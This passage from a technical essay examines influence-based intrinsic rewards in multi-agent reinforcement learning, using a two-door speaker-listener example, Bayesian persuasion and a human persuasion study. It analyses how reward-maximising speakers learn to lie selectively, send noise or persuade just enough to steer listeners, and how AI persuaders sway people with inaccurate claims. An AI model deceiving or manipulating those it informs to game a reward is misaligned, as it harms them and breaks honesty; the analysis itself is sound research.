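The most relevant warning comes from a smaller test in which EIPO's gains were less consistent. The test used another curiosity bonus, which rewards the agent when it fails to predict what happens next. In Kaboom, the screen flashes bright colours when the agent dies, so the agent received a bonus for dying, and EIPO narrowed but did not close the gap with task-only training. In Enduro, where the bonus and the task conflicted strongly, EIPO could not fully switch off the bonus and performed poorly. An influence bonus can oppose the task just as strongly. It also lasts longer, because a curiosity bonus tends to fade as the agent learns its surroundings, while a speaker can keep influencing a responsive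 listener indefinitely.

A learning listener is also a problem, because the task-only policy's return then depends on what the listener has learned. If the listener has learned to ignore all messages because the speaker lied early on, the task-only policy and the mixed policy earn the same return. The measured shortfall is then zero and μ stops rising, even though an honest speaker with a trusting listener would have earned more.

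### Bonuses that cancel out

Potential-based shaping avoids the search for a multiplier by restricting the form of the bonus. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, start from a potential Φ, a function that gives every state a number, such as how close the state is to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the bonus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

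where γ is the discount factor, the number by which each step of delay multiplies a reward. Over three steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. After N steps of this telescoping sum, only γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) is left. In a task that ends, the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero, which removes the first term. If the task never ends, discounting shrinks that term toward zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potential stays bounded.

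Only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent has no control over its starting state, so the bonus changes every policy's return by the same amount. The same argument works from any later state. If Q(s, a) is the best return the agent can get after taking action a in state s, the bonus changes it to Q(s, a) − Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions stays the same.

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) cites the example of a simulated bicycle whose designers rewarded it for moving towards a goal. It learned to ride in small circles, earning a reward each time it approached the goal but never reaching it. If the reward had been the change in a potential, a full circle would have earned exactly zero without discounting, because the penalty for riding away would have cancelled the reward for coming back.

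Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, adding any other kind of bonus may make a policy that is worse at the task score best overall. A potential-based bonus can still speed up learning. Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that it has the same effect as starting the learner with higher value estimates for states with high potential. These estimates guide early exploration, and experience then corrects them.

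### Several agents

With several agents, the best policy for one depends on what the others do, so the usual goal is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Devlin and Kudenko (2011) extended the guarantee to this case in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*. If the other agents' policies stay fixed, the telescoping sum changes the return of every policy an agent could choose by the same amount, −Φ(s₀). This doesn't change the agent's best responses, so the equilibria stay the same however many agents receive such bonuses. Devlin and Kudenko later proved in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that the result still holds if the potential changes over time.

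But the bonus can affect which equilibrium the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko showed this in a small game where one agent first chooses between a safe reward of 9 and a gamble. In the gamble, the two agents receive 10 if they pick the same action and lose 10 if they don't. Over 100 runs, agents without a bonus learned to coordinate 72% of the time. A potential that favoured coordination raised this to 100%. With a potential that favoured mismatches, the agents never coordinated, but they settled on the safe choice, which is also an equilibrium. They settled on mismatching only when they received a bonus that lacked the potential form and included 30 points for a mismatch.

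The two-door example has the same difficulty when both agents learn and share the payoff. In one equilibrium, the speaker is honest and the listener follows it, and in another, the speaker sends noise and the listener always goes left. Potential-based shaping preserves both equilibria, and a poorly chosen potential could steer the agents towards the noisy one.

### Converting an influence bonus

A raw influence bonus isn't potential-based. In a single round of the two-door example, a potential-based bonus would equal −Φ(s₀) for either message, because the starting state is the same and the final potential is zero. The influence bonus does depend on the message, since an honest speaker earns far more for the rarer "right" than for "left". In longer tasks, the bonus also rewards repetition, such as a speaker repeatedly opening and shutting a door. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns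 that bonuses repeated at every step can lead agents to prolong an episode.

Forbes and colleagues developed a way to convert such bonuses, called Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (PBIM). The agent receives its bonus as usual until the last step, when the program deducts everything it has received. If the episode has N steps, numbered from 0, the last one brings

F′ = −Σ γⁿ⁻⁽ᴺ⁻¹⁾ F(n), summed over n = 0 to N − 2

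The power of γ cancels the discounting, so the discounted total is exactly zero. The bonus can still help exploration, because a learner takes time to connect the final deduction with the earlier bonuses. Forbes and colleagues describe this delay as an advantage.

Their proof requires a bonus that doesn't depend on the agent's later actions. They note that this excludes most versions of empowerment. A bonus for influencing the listener's next action seems to meet this requirement, but one for influencing the listener's whole future path may not.

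Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), a more general version of PBIM, can deduct each bonus after a fixed delay instead of waiting until the end of the episode. The researchers tested both methods in a small maze where the agent needs a key to open a door and reach the goal. The bonus was for visiting squares the agent had seldom visited in that episode, which gave it a reason to dawdle. In the setting with the strongest incentive to dawdle, an agent with the plain bonus took 62 steps on average after training. GRM cut this to between 36 and 38 steps. PBIM cut it to 51, but only when the researchers subtracted the average bonus from each bonus. Without that adjustment, the PBIM agent almost never reached the goal, and neither did an agent without any bonus.

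*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the conversions in a harder environment, Montezuma's Revenge, where they did much worse. PBIM never earned any task reward, because the final deduction grows exponentially with the length of the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 1,000 steps, a bonus of 1 at the first step leads to a deduction of about 23,000 at the last. GRM did worse than the plain bonus. A schedule that lowered the bonus to zero halfway through training also did worse, though that difference fell just short of statistical significance. Performance under the schedule dropped sharply as the bonus neared zero and never recovered, so phasing out an influence bonus may carry the same risk.

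ADOPS, a method Forbes and colleagues proposed in 2025, changes the bonus only where it would alter the ranking of actions. If an action is worse for the task than the current policy's average, the program lowers the action's bonus until its total value is also below average. If an action is at least as good as the average for the task, the program raises its bonus where necessary so that its total value is at least average too. These corrections rely on the program's own estimates of each action's value, which are poor early in training. A variant that phases in the corrections did significantly better than the plain bonus (p = 0.038), with 20 runs of each.

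*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the guarantees for PBIM and GRM apply only to tasks that end. *TACO* (2026) adds a potential-based bonus when training language models to use tools, but it doesn't claim the full guarantee because its potential is an estimate and its training procedure rescales the rewards.

### Protecting the task is different from protecting the listener

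Forbes and colleagues wrote in 2024 that an agent that has reached an optimal policy cannot "hack" a converted bonus. They meant that the agent can't profit from the bonus at the expense of its task. The listener can still lose, and how much it loses depends on what the speaker's task rewards. The table shows the result in the two-door example when the speaker meets EIPO's constraint exactly and the listener follows 90% of messages:

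| When the speaker earns task reward | Speaker's best task policy | Listener's return |
|---|---|---|
| When the listener finds the reward | Always honest | 0.90 |
| In every round, whatever the listener does | Any | 0.38 to 0.62 |
| When the listener misses the reward | Always lying | 0.10 |

Without a speaker, the listener earns 0.85.

In the top row, honesty is the only policy with the highest task return, so no bonus can make lying worthwhile if the constraint is enforced exactly. If enforcement is looser and the speaker only has to come within 10% of the best task return, it can lie in 13% of left-door rounds, which leaves the listener with 0.81.

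In the middle row, every policy earns the same task reward, so every policy meets the constraint, the shortfall is always zero, and μ never rises. EIPO then favours the policies with the largest influence bonus, all of which harm the listener. Converting the bonus to potential form removes this preference at the end of training, but doesn't replace it with a preference for honesty. The speaker could end up with any policy, including one it learned from the early bonuses. ADOPS also aims to keep equally good actions tied.

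The listener does worse in the bottom row than under a very large unconstrained bonus, which would push a hostile speaker to tell the truth sometimes. The constraint rules this out, because a speaker that sometimes tells the truth gives up task reward. Potential-based shaping likewise leaves constant lying as the speaker's best policy.

Keeping the best task policy unchanged can also prevent agents from helping each other. In the Box Trapped experiment of Jaques and colleagues, the free agent released the trapped one only when it had the influence bonus. If opening the box costs the free agent even a little task reward, leaving it shut is the best task policy, and a bonus that fully protects the task can't make release the better choice. Likewise, if cleaning the river in Cleanup is never in an agent's own interest, no potential-based bonus will change that. The influence bonus may have raised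 the group's score in Cleanup partly by changing what was best for each agent, a change these methods are designed to prevent.

A potential based on the listener's welfare gives a fully trained speaker no added reason to leave the listener better off. Suppose Φ is the listener's expected return. The speaker then gains a bonus when it improves the listener's prospects and loses some of it when it worsens them, but with the final potential set to zero, the total is still −Φ(s₀) whatever the speaker does. If the task gives the speaker no reason to help the listener, the bonus can provide a lasting one only by changing which policy is best.

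## Relying on a listener that can ignore the speaker

Protecting the speaker's best task policy does not protect a listener whose losses don't reduce the speaker's reward. Jaques and colleagues argued that a bonus for influence through messages has a built-in safeguard, because the listener can ignore any message. The listener's action policy trains only on task reward, so it will learn to react to a message only if reacting increases that reward. The speaker therefore has to send useful information to gain influence.

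Until now, the two-door listener has followed a fixed share of messages, whatever they were worth. Suppose it instead learns the best response to each speaker:

| Speaker | Listener's best response | Influence bonus (bits) | Listener's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Follow the message | 0.610 | 1.00 |
| Liar | Take the other door | 0.610 | 1.00 |
| Coin-flipping | Always go left | 0 | 0.85 |

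Coin-flipping earned the largest bonus with the gullible listener, but it earns nothing with a listener that can ignore the speaker. The liar keeps its influence, but its messages now help the listener as much as honest ones do. No speaker can push this listener below the 0.85 it earns alone, because the listener can always go left.

### The communication experiment

Jaques and colleagues tested the idea in Cleanup and Harvest. At every step, each of the five agents sends one symbol with no built-in meaning, and the others see it at the next step. Each agent's network has two outputs that share a memory. One picks actions and trains on the agent's own task reward. The other picks symbols and trains on αe + βc, where c measures how much the agent's last symbol shifted the other agents' actions.

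The best weight on the message policy's task reward, α, was 1 in Harvest and 0 in Cleanup, so the message policy in Cleanup received no task reward. Jaques and colleagues concluded that influence alone can be enough to train an effective message policy. In both games, agents whose message policy was rewarded for influence learned faster than agents whose message policy trained only on task reward, and they had a higher collective reward for most of training.

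The Cleanup result is the best evidence for the self-policing argument, since a message policy with α = 0 isn't directly rewarded for helping anyone. But speaking and listening aren't fully separate. Every agent does both, and the two policies share layers, so the influence bonus may also shape the part of the network used for listening.

An agent's influence exceeded its own average in fewer than 10% of timesteps. When Jaques and colleagues looked only at moments of average or higher influence, they found high mutual information between one agent's symbol and another's next action. Agents without the influence bonus showed almost none. Jaques and colleagues interpreted this as selective listening, in which a listener ignores a speaker until the speaker has a useful message.

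But influence can be rare even when the listener isn't selective. The original two-door listener follows 90% of messages, useful or not, yet an honest speaker's influence is above average in only 15% of rounds, when the speaker sends the rarer message "right". If the right door held the reward in 5% of rounds, influence would be above average in only 5% of rounds. Finding high mutual information in the most influential moments is also close to circular, because the influence bonus is an estimate of mutual information. The coordination score is the highest value for any pair of agents, so one attentive pair could produce a high score.

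The remaining evidence is a correlation between how strongly messages influenced agents and how much task reward those agents earned. Jaques and colleagues sampled 100 conditions with different hyperparameters and random seeds, and found correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest (both p < 0.001). They took this as evidence that the messages carried useful information.

A correlation between influence and reward across conditions can't establish that influence caused the higher reward, because the conditions differ in other ways too. For example, a better learning rate may produce agents that collect more apples and also respond more to what they observe, including messages. Influence and reward would then rise together even if the messages were useless or harmful.

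Suppose that in half of the conditions, the two-door listener learns nothing and picks doors at random. The speaker has no influence, and the listener earns 0.50. In the other half, the listener learns to prefer the left door but also reacts to the speaker, who chooses messages by coin flip. It goes left 95% of the time after "left" and 65% after "right", and earns 0.71, which is 0.14 less than it would earn by ignoring the messages and always going left. Influence and return are perfectly correlated across these conditions, even though the messages lower the listener's return wherever it reacts to them.

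A direct test would change only the messages, for instance by replacing a trained speaker's symbols with random ones to see whether the listener's reward falls. Eccles and colleagues made a related comparison in a task where the speaker and the listener each see a handwritten digit and the listener has to name the sum. Repeatedly during training, they calculated the highest reward a listener could get with the speaker's current messages and subtracted the highest reward it could get without messages. In the two-door example, this difference is 0.15 for both the honest speaker and the liar, and zero for the coin-flipper. It measures how much the messages could help a listener, which may be more than they help the actual listener.

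### Short encounters and slow learners

Jaques and colleagues concede that their result may depend on agents meeting repeatedly. Over repeated meetings, a speaker that keeps lying loses influence. If the agents meet only once, the listener has no history with the speaker and no later chance to ignore it.

The listener can then rely only on its experience of speakers in general, so an unreliable speaker can benefit from the reputation of reliable ones. Suppose the two-door listener meets a new speaker every round. Most speakers are honest but some flip coins, and the listener can't tell which. Following "right" is worthwhile as long as that message is correct at least half the time, which holds until coin-flippers make up 30% of speakers. If they make up 20%, the listener follows every message and earns 0.90 on average, more than it would alone. But it earns only 0.50 with each coin-flipper,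 and the coin-flippers lose no influence.

When the agents do meet repeatedly, the listener's protection depends on how quickly it learns. Consider a listener that follows "right" as long as that message has been correct at least as often as it has been wrong. After 1,000 honest rounds, about 150 "right" messages have been correct and none wrong. The speaker then starts choosing its messages by coin flip. Each round now adds an average of 0.075 correct "right" messages and 0.425 wrong ones, so the wrong ones take about 430 rounds to catch up. Over those 430 rounds, the listener follows random messages and loses everything it gained from the honest rounds, while the speaker's bonus rises from 0.610 bits to 1 bit per round.

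Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, studied speakers that exploit learning listeners. They compare a speaker's earnings with U*, the most it could earn by committing to one messaging policy against a listener that knows the policy and responds perfectly. Many learning methods guarantee low regret, meaning that in hindsight no fixed response to each message would have done much better. A speaker that changes its policy over time can sometimes earn well above U* against such a listener, particularly if the listener favours whatever has worked best on average so far.

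A stricter guarantee, low swap regret, prevents this. A listener with low swap regret couldn't have gained much by replacing one action with another every time it took the first. With two doors, low regret implies low swap regret, so the extra profit can arise only in games with more than two actions. Lin and Chen assume that the speaker's payoff depends on the listener's action and the state of the world, which doesn't quite describe an influence bonus. Neural networks like those in Cleanup generally have neither guarantee.

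### Influence the listener cannot refuse

The self-policing argument applies only to messages. A listener can't disregard a barred door, however sceptical it has become.

A message backed by a threat is harder to classify. Agents in Cleanup and Harvest could make such threats with their beams. Suppose the coin-flipping speaker in the two-door example can fine the listener for disobeying. When the message is "right", the listener earns 0.15 on average if it obeys and 0.85 minus the fine if it disobeys. If the fine is above 0.70, the listener does best to obey, and its average return across both messages is 0.50. It obeys because this raises its task reward, as the argument requires, but it would earn 0.85 if the speaker weren't there. In the communication experiment, the bonus trained only the message policy, so it gave agents no direct reason to enforce their messages with the beam.

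The argument also fails if the listener is rewarded for being influenced. In the basic experiment, where agents influenced each other through ordinary actions, Jaques and colleagues also tried giving the bonus to the listener, which sometimes helped. The best setting in Cleanup included the listener's bonus, while the best setting in Harvest did not. They left it out of the communication experiment, so it doesn't undermine those results. But the score of 190 for basic influence in Cleanup came from listeners that were rewarded for being influenced.

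A bonus for being influenced can make it worthwhile for the listener to obey noise. Suppose the two-door listener receives λ for each bit of influence. With a speaker that chooses its messages by coin flip, the listener earns 0.85 by ignoring the messages and 0.50 + λ by obeying them, so obeying earns more once λ exceeds 0.35.

Eccles and colleagues reward listeners for reacting to messages because a listener can also be too sceptical. They point out that if a task has a single best policy without messages, the listener should ignore any speaker whose messages are close enough to random. The speaker then cannot learn that its messages are improving. For example, the two-door listener ignores a speaker that is honest in some rounds and flips a coin in the rest, unless at least 70% of the rounds are honest.

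The reward is the total difference between the listener's action probabilities with and without the messages. The speaker and listener share the task reward in the experiments, so the speaker has little reason to exploit a listener that reacts too readily.

### Persuading a rational listener

A speaker can steer a listener without helping it, even if the listener faces no threats, gets no payment for being influenced, and has learned exactly how reliable each message is.

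*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor and a judge. The defendant is guilty with probability 30%. The judge wants the correct verdict, but the prosecutor wants a conviction even if the defendant is innocent. The prosecutor designs the investigation but must report its result honestly, and the judge knows the design. Without an investigation, the judge always acquits and is right 70% of the time. An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to convictions in 30% of cases.

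The prosecutor can do better with a test that flags every guilty defendant and also 3/7 of the innocent ones:

P(flag) = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

P(guilty | flag) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

A flag leaves the judge indifferent between the two verdicts, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then convicts. (If the test flagged slightly fewer innocent people, she would strictly prefer to convict.) She convicts in 60% of cases and is right in half of those. She is right in all of the 40% where she acquits, so she is right 70% of the time overall, the same as without an investigation.

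The judge can't end up worse off on average, because she could always ignore the result and acquit. That option also limits the prosecutor. Wrongful convictions can't outnumber correct ones, or the judge would stop trusting the flag, so the conviction rate can't exceed twice the probability of guilt. Within that limit, the prosecutor raises the conviction rate from zero to 60% and gets the whole benefit of the investigation.

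An influence bonus rewards the same strategy. In the two-door example, the speaker can send "right" in the 15% of rounds when the right door has the reward and in another 15% of all rounds when it doesn't, which means lying in about 18% of left-door rounds. "Right" is then correct half the time, so the listener does equally well by following it or ignoring it. If the listener follows it, it goes right in 30% of rounds and the speaker earns 0.881 bits, compared with 0.610 for honesty. No policy earns the speaker more against a listener that responds perfectly. The listener's return is 0.85, the same as without a speaker. So influential messages do have to contain information, as Jaques and colleagues hypothesised, but the speaker can add just enough lies to cancel its value to the listener.

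The prosecutor's strategy depends on committing to a test in advance and reporting the result honestly. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender without this commitment gains no more from persuasion than a sender with it, and may gain less. But Lin and Chen show that a speaker that can't commit can still earn nearly U* against a low-regret listener by using the same policy in every round. Jaques and colleagues count on repeated meetings to make lying unprofitable. A speaker that lies too often does lose its influence, but one that lies in moderation can use those meetings to build the track record it needs.

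The speaker may not need to understand the listener in advance either. *Online Bayesian Persuasion Without a Clue* (2024) aims to design learning algorithms for a speaker that knows neither the prior probabilities nor the listener's payoffs and learns only from the listener's actions.

The listener would do better if it followed "right" only when at least 75% of those messages were correct. The speaker could then lie in no more than 5% of rounds, and the listener would earn 0.95. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that if both sides can commit, the listener can force full disclosure by promising to take the speaker's least favourite action whenever any doubt remains. Training on task reward works against such a promise, because following a message that is correct 51% of the time earns slightly more than ignoring it, so the listener learns to follow it. Independent information helps more reliably.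 Even a little extra evidence after a flag would improve the judge's decisions.

The guarantee also covers only the listener that receives the message. In Harvest, a message that leads one agent to the last apples in a patch helps that agent and leaves less for everyone else. The listener has good reason to follow it, and the speaker earns its bonus.

### Human listeners

People can also ignore a speaker. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on how well this protects them, from four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI system or a human who tried to persuade them, and then rated the policy again. They could end the conversation after the second exchange.

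The AI systems changed opinions more than any human group did. Their advantage was 8.2 points over ordinary people, 5.6 over top performers from a persuasion tournament, 5.9 over professional canvassers and 4.6 over elite debaters. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, while talking to professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

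The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it gives. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message lengths and typing speeds, it did no better than coached debaters. Across groups, the number of factual claims per conversation predicted opinion change (R² = 0.89) better than the number of accurate claims did (R² = 0.75).

Ignoring messages protects a listener only if the listener can tell which ones to ignore, and these participants mostly couldn't. The share of a persuader's claims that an automated fact-checker judged inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with opinion change.

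This study tests the self-policing argument under harder conditions than it was meant for. Participants were talking to strangers, and their pay didn't depend on reaching a correct view, so they had no task reward from which to learn whom to trust. The study also doesn't show that persuasion left them worse off, since policy opinions have no correct answer and some of the AI systems were more accurate than the human persuaders.

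The effects also faded. Among participants who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. This fading would do little to deter a speaker with an influence bonus, because the bonus rewards the change when it happens, whether or not it lasts.

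## Paying for influence only when the listener does well

Letting the listener ignore messages limits how much a speaker can harm it, but the speaker's bonus still doesn't depend on whether the listener benefits. The obvious fix is to multiply influence by the listener's reward. The speaker then gets no bonus for changing the listener's behaviour unless the listener also does well.

### The PIMAEX formula

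Kölle and colleagues put this idea into a general formula. The bonus for speaker j is a sum over all the listeners k:

r_j = Σ [ α · PI(j→k) + β · PI(j→k) · r_k + γ · VI(j→k) ]

Here α, β and γ are the weights of the three terms, so α and β mean something different than in r = αe + βc. PI stands for policy influence, the change in the listener's action probabilities, and the α term is essentially the bonus of Jaques and colleagues. The β term, which is new, multiplies influence by r_k, a weighted mix of the listener's task and curiosity rewards. The γ term rewards value influence, a change in the listener's expected future return, and resembles a measure from *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration* (2019).

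A designer can measure the influence in the β term in two ways. One is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, as in the original bonus. The other, pointwise mutual information (PMI), looks only at the action b that the listener actually took after message m:

PMI = log( p(b | m) / p(b) )

PMI is positive if the message made that action more likely and negative if it made the action less likely. So if the listener does well by going against the message, the speaker loses reward.

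### Why noise still pays

With the KL divergence and a listener whose reward is either 1 or 0, the β term equals the speaker's influence bonus when the listener does well and zero when the listener does badly. The original two-door listener follows 90% of messages regardless of how reliable they are. The honest speaker averages 0.291 bits of influence and the listener finds the reward in 90% of rounds, so the speaker earns 0.291 × 0.90 = 0.262. The coin-flipper earns 0.531 × 0.50 = 0.266, and the liar earns 0.291 × 0.10 = 0.029.

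| Speaker | KL influence × listener's reward | PMI × listener's reward | Listener's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.262 | 0.432 | 0.90 |
| Coin-flipping | 0.266 | 0.266 | 0.50 |
| Liar | 0.029 | −0.141 | 0.10 |

The gate removes nine tenths of the liar's bonus, but the coin-flipper still earns slightly more than the honest speaker. It earns a bonus in only half of the rounds, but each bonus is nearly twice as large, and the coin-flipper is not penalized for the rounds in which it misleads the listener.

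A speaker can do better than either by lying selectively. If it tells the truth whenever the right door has the reward and lies about 48% of the time when the left door has it, it earns 0.332, the most any speaker can earn under this rule, and the listener's return falls to 0.57. The lies make a truthful "left" more surprising, which raises the influence of that message from 0.072 bits to 0.645, though most of the lies earn nothing themselves.

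PMI ranks the three speakers correctly. When an honest speaker's listener finds the reward, it has always followed the message, so the speaker gets full credit for the action. A liar's listener finds the reward only by disobeying, so PMI penalizes the liar each time the listener succeeds. But the coin-flipper still earns 0.266, and complete honesty earns barely more than occasional lying. A speaker that lies in 20% of left-door rounds earns 0.430 under PMI, compared with 0.432 for complete honesty, and I wouldn't expect a difference of 0.002 to affect training. Those lies leave the listener with 0.76, less than the 0.85 it would get without a speaker.

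Even that small advantage depends on the listener sometimes disobeying. If the listener follows every message, PMI and the KL divergence are equal, because the listener takes its chosen action with probability 1. The honest speaker then earns 0.610, but a speaker that lies in about 42% of left-door rounds earns 0.650 and leaves the listener with 0.64 instead of 1.00. So here, too, lying becomes more rewarding as the listener's trust grows.

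These results use the baseline of Jaques and colleagues, which gives more weight to messages the speaker sends often. The implementation of Kölle and colleagues instead averages with equal weights over the messages the speaker did not send. With two messages there is only one alternative, so each message has the same influence however rare it is (2.54 bits when the listener follows 90% of messages). The KL bonus is then a fixed multiple of the listener's reward. It is 2.28 for the honest speaker, 1.27 for the coin-flipper and 0.25 for the liar, so honesty becomes the best policy by a wide margin. This easy change removes the extra bonus for rare messages, but the coin-flipper still receives a positive bonus. If the listener always obeys, the divergence is infinite and the designer has to cap it.

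### Charging for losses

A signed payment also deducts something when the speaker harms the listener. One way to get this is to score a miss as −1 instead of 0. The table shows KL influence (with the original baseline) times the listener's reward on three different scales:

| Speaker | Hit 1, miss 0 | Hit 1, miss −1 | Hit 0, miss −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.262 | 0.233 | −0.029 |
| Coin-flipping | 0.266 | 0 | −0.266 |
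| Liar | 0.029 | −0.233 | −0.262 |

With the middle scale, the coin-flipper's lucky and unlucky rounds cancel out, and the speaker does best by being honest whether the listener follows 90% of messages or all of them.

But all three columns describe the same game. Doubling the listener's reward, or subtracting a constant from it, doesn't change which door the listener should pick. It does change which speaker gets the most reward, because the speaker's reward is a product. On the last scale, even the honest speaker loses reward on average. It would do better to say "left" every time, which has no influence and so loses no reward, although the listener's chance of success would fall from 0.90 to 0.78. Many environments give rewards on this scale, such as a penalty for each step until the agent reaches its goal.

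The middle scale has a subtler fault. It treats a success rate of 50% as break-even, but the listener gets 85% on its own. If the listener follows only 80% of messages and otherwise takes the other door, an honest speaker lowers its success rate to 80% and still earns 0.088. To penalize this harm, the designer has to set the zero point at 85%. The original honest speaker would then earn 0.015, the coin-flipper −0.186 and the liar −0.218. This baseline is easy to find in a game with two doors, but in Cleanup nobody knows in advance what each agent would earn without each of the others.

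Multiplying two signed quantities can also reward a speaker for harm, because the product of two negatives is positive. If a miss is worth −1 and the designer uses PMI, the speaker earns a bonus whenever the listener goes against the message and misses. An honest speaker gets this bonus for good advice that the listener didn't take, and it makes up 0.141 of the 0.573 that the speaker earns. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) uses the effect deliberately. An agent called a Reciprocator keeps a running balance of how much another agent has helped or hurt it, and its bonus is that balance times its own current effect on the other agent's expected return. It is therefore rewarded for harming an agent that has harmed it. The threat is meant to teach the other agent to cooperate, but the agent being harmed is still worse off in the meantime.

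### Harm that falls outside the product

In a longer task, the β term also misses delayed effects, because Kölle and colleagues designed it to capture short-term influence. It multiplies influence by the reward the listener gets at about the same time. In Harvest, a speaker whose message sends the listener to the last apple in a patch gets a bonus when the listener eats it. The patch then stops growing apples, but the β term does not connect that loss to the message.

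A speaker could also create a problem and earn a bonus for solving it. In the variant of Box Trapped where the speaker can lock the listener in, a trapped listener gets a reward of 0, so the product of influence and reward for locking the door is also 0. If the speaker then opens the door and the listener reaches an apple it wouldn't otherwise have reached, the product is positive. Whether the speaker earns this bonus depends on how the designer matches influence with reward over time, but locking the door isn't penalized either way. Allowing negative rewards only helps if the listener gets one for being locked in.

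### The test in Consume/Explore

Kölle and colleagues tested their formula in a game called Consume/Explore. Each of four agents has a private production line that initially makes one item every 10 steps. At each step, an agent can do nothing, consume an item for a reward of 1, or explore. Exploring earns nothing immediately, but 2,000 successful explorations raise every agent's production by one item per cycle, up to five. Exploration is certain to succeed only if at least two agents explore at the same step. An episode lasts 5,000 steps.

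The agents send each other messages, as in the communication experiment of Jaques and colleagues. The researchers compared agents using one term of the formula at a time with two groups that had no influence bonus, one trained on task reward alone and the other on task reward plus a curiosity bonus. They trained each type of agent with three random seeds and then ran 200 episodes per seed.

All three versions of the influence bonus led to a higher total return than curiosity alone, which did better than task reward alone. The β agents had the highest return, with the least variation. The α agents, which earned their bonus for influence whether or not it helped anyone, explored the most. This surprised the researchers, who had expected a share in other agents' curiosity rewards to lead to more exploration. Two of the four β agents explored a lot, while the other two mostly consumed and rarely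 explored.

The result is encouraging for the β term, but it provides little evidence about the idea of rewarding influence when the listener does well. In the best β agents, r_k gave the listener's task reward a weight of 0 and its curiosity reward a weight of 1. The speaker therefore earned its bonus for leading the listener to something unfamiliar, whether or not the listener's score improved. The message policy also put zero weight on the speaker's own task reward. It trained only on the bonus, with a weight of 2.752, the value that Jaques and colleagues had found best for messages in Cleanup.

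The comparison between versions is also confounded, because the best β agents used PMI while the best α agents used the KL divergence, and message training had about 13 times as much weight in the β agents' overall training. The 600 episodes come from only three training runs per type, so they give a more precise measure of those particular agents' behavior than of the method's usual performance.

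The game also gives agents little reason to manipulate each other. An agent needs only one step in ten to consume everything it makes at the lowest production level, and one step in two at the highest, so exploring rarely means giving up food. A failed exploration has no penalty, and no agent can take items from another or get in its way. The two β agents that mostly consumed were letting the others do the work, but it's impossible to tell from the page of results whether messages contributed to this. The researchers list the single small task and the short training among the limitations.

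### Sorting episodes by return

Li and colleagues apply the same principle to whole episodes. Their method, PMIC, rewards agents for coordinating in the way they did in their best episodes and penalises them for coordinating in the way they did in the rest. It measures coordination as the mutual information between the state of the environment s and the joint action u of all the agents:

I(s; u) = H(u) − H(u | s)

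This is high when the agents together do many different things, but do them predictably in each situation.

The motivating example was the rescue game in which two agents can coordinate perfectly on the wrong animal. Both agents receive the payoff shown here, where the rows give the first agent's catch and the columns the second's:

| | A | B | C | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | −30 | 0 | −30 |
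| B | −30 | 7 | 6 | −30 |
| C | 0 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| None | −30 | −10 | 0 | 0 |

Trying to rescue A has the highest possible payoff but is risky with an untrained partner. If the partner's result is equally likely to be any of the four, A averages −12.25 and C averages 2.75, so early learning favours C. From there the agents can improve one at a time, since switching one agent to B raises the payoff from 5 to 6, and switching the other raises it to 7. But if both rescue B and one of them tries A, the payoff drops from 7 to −30. A bonus for mutual information strengthens whatever coordination the agents already have, which makes this trap harder to leave. One method that fell into it is VM3-AC, which adds the mutual information between the agents' simultaneous actions to their return. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2023) present VM3-AC in *A Variational Approach to Mutual Information-Based Coordination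 for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* and report that it does well on tasks that need close coordination.

PMIC works as follows:

1. After each episode, the program compares the team's return with two numbers: the average return of recent episodes, and the lowest return in a store of superior episodes.
2. If the return is higher than both, the episode goes into the superior store, and once that store is full it replaces the worst episode there. Otherwise, it goes into a store of inferior episodes, which discards its oldest entries first.
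3. One neural network learns to estimate a lower bound on the mutual information from the superior store. A second network learns an upper bound from the inferior store.
4. At each step, the team receives its task reward plus α times the first estimate minus β times the second.

Here α and β are the weights of the two estimates. Because of the minus sign, the payment can be positive or negative. The bonus for an action depends on whether similar actions went well in the past, not on how the current episode turns out.

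That difference would help in the two-door example. Suppose the program sorts rounds by whether the listener found the reward, and the networks can see the door, the message and the listener's choice. The coin-flipper's message named the correct door in 90% of the rounds where the listener succeeded, and the wrong door in 90% of the rounds where the listener failed. The superior store would then contain mostly honest messages even though the speaker was only guessing, so the bonus would push the speaker towards honesty. With a gated bonus, the coin-flipper just keeps what it earned in rounds where the listener happened to succeed.

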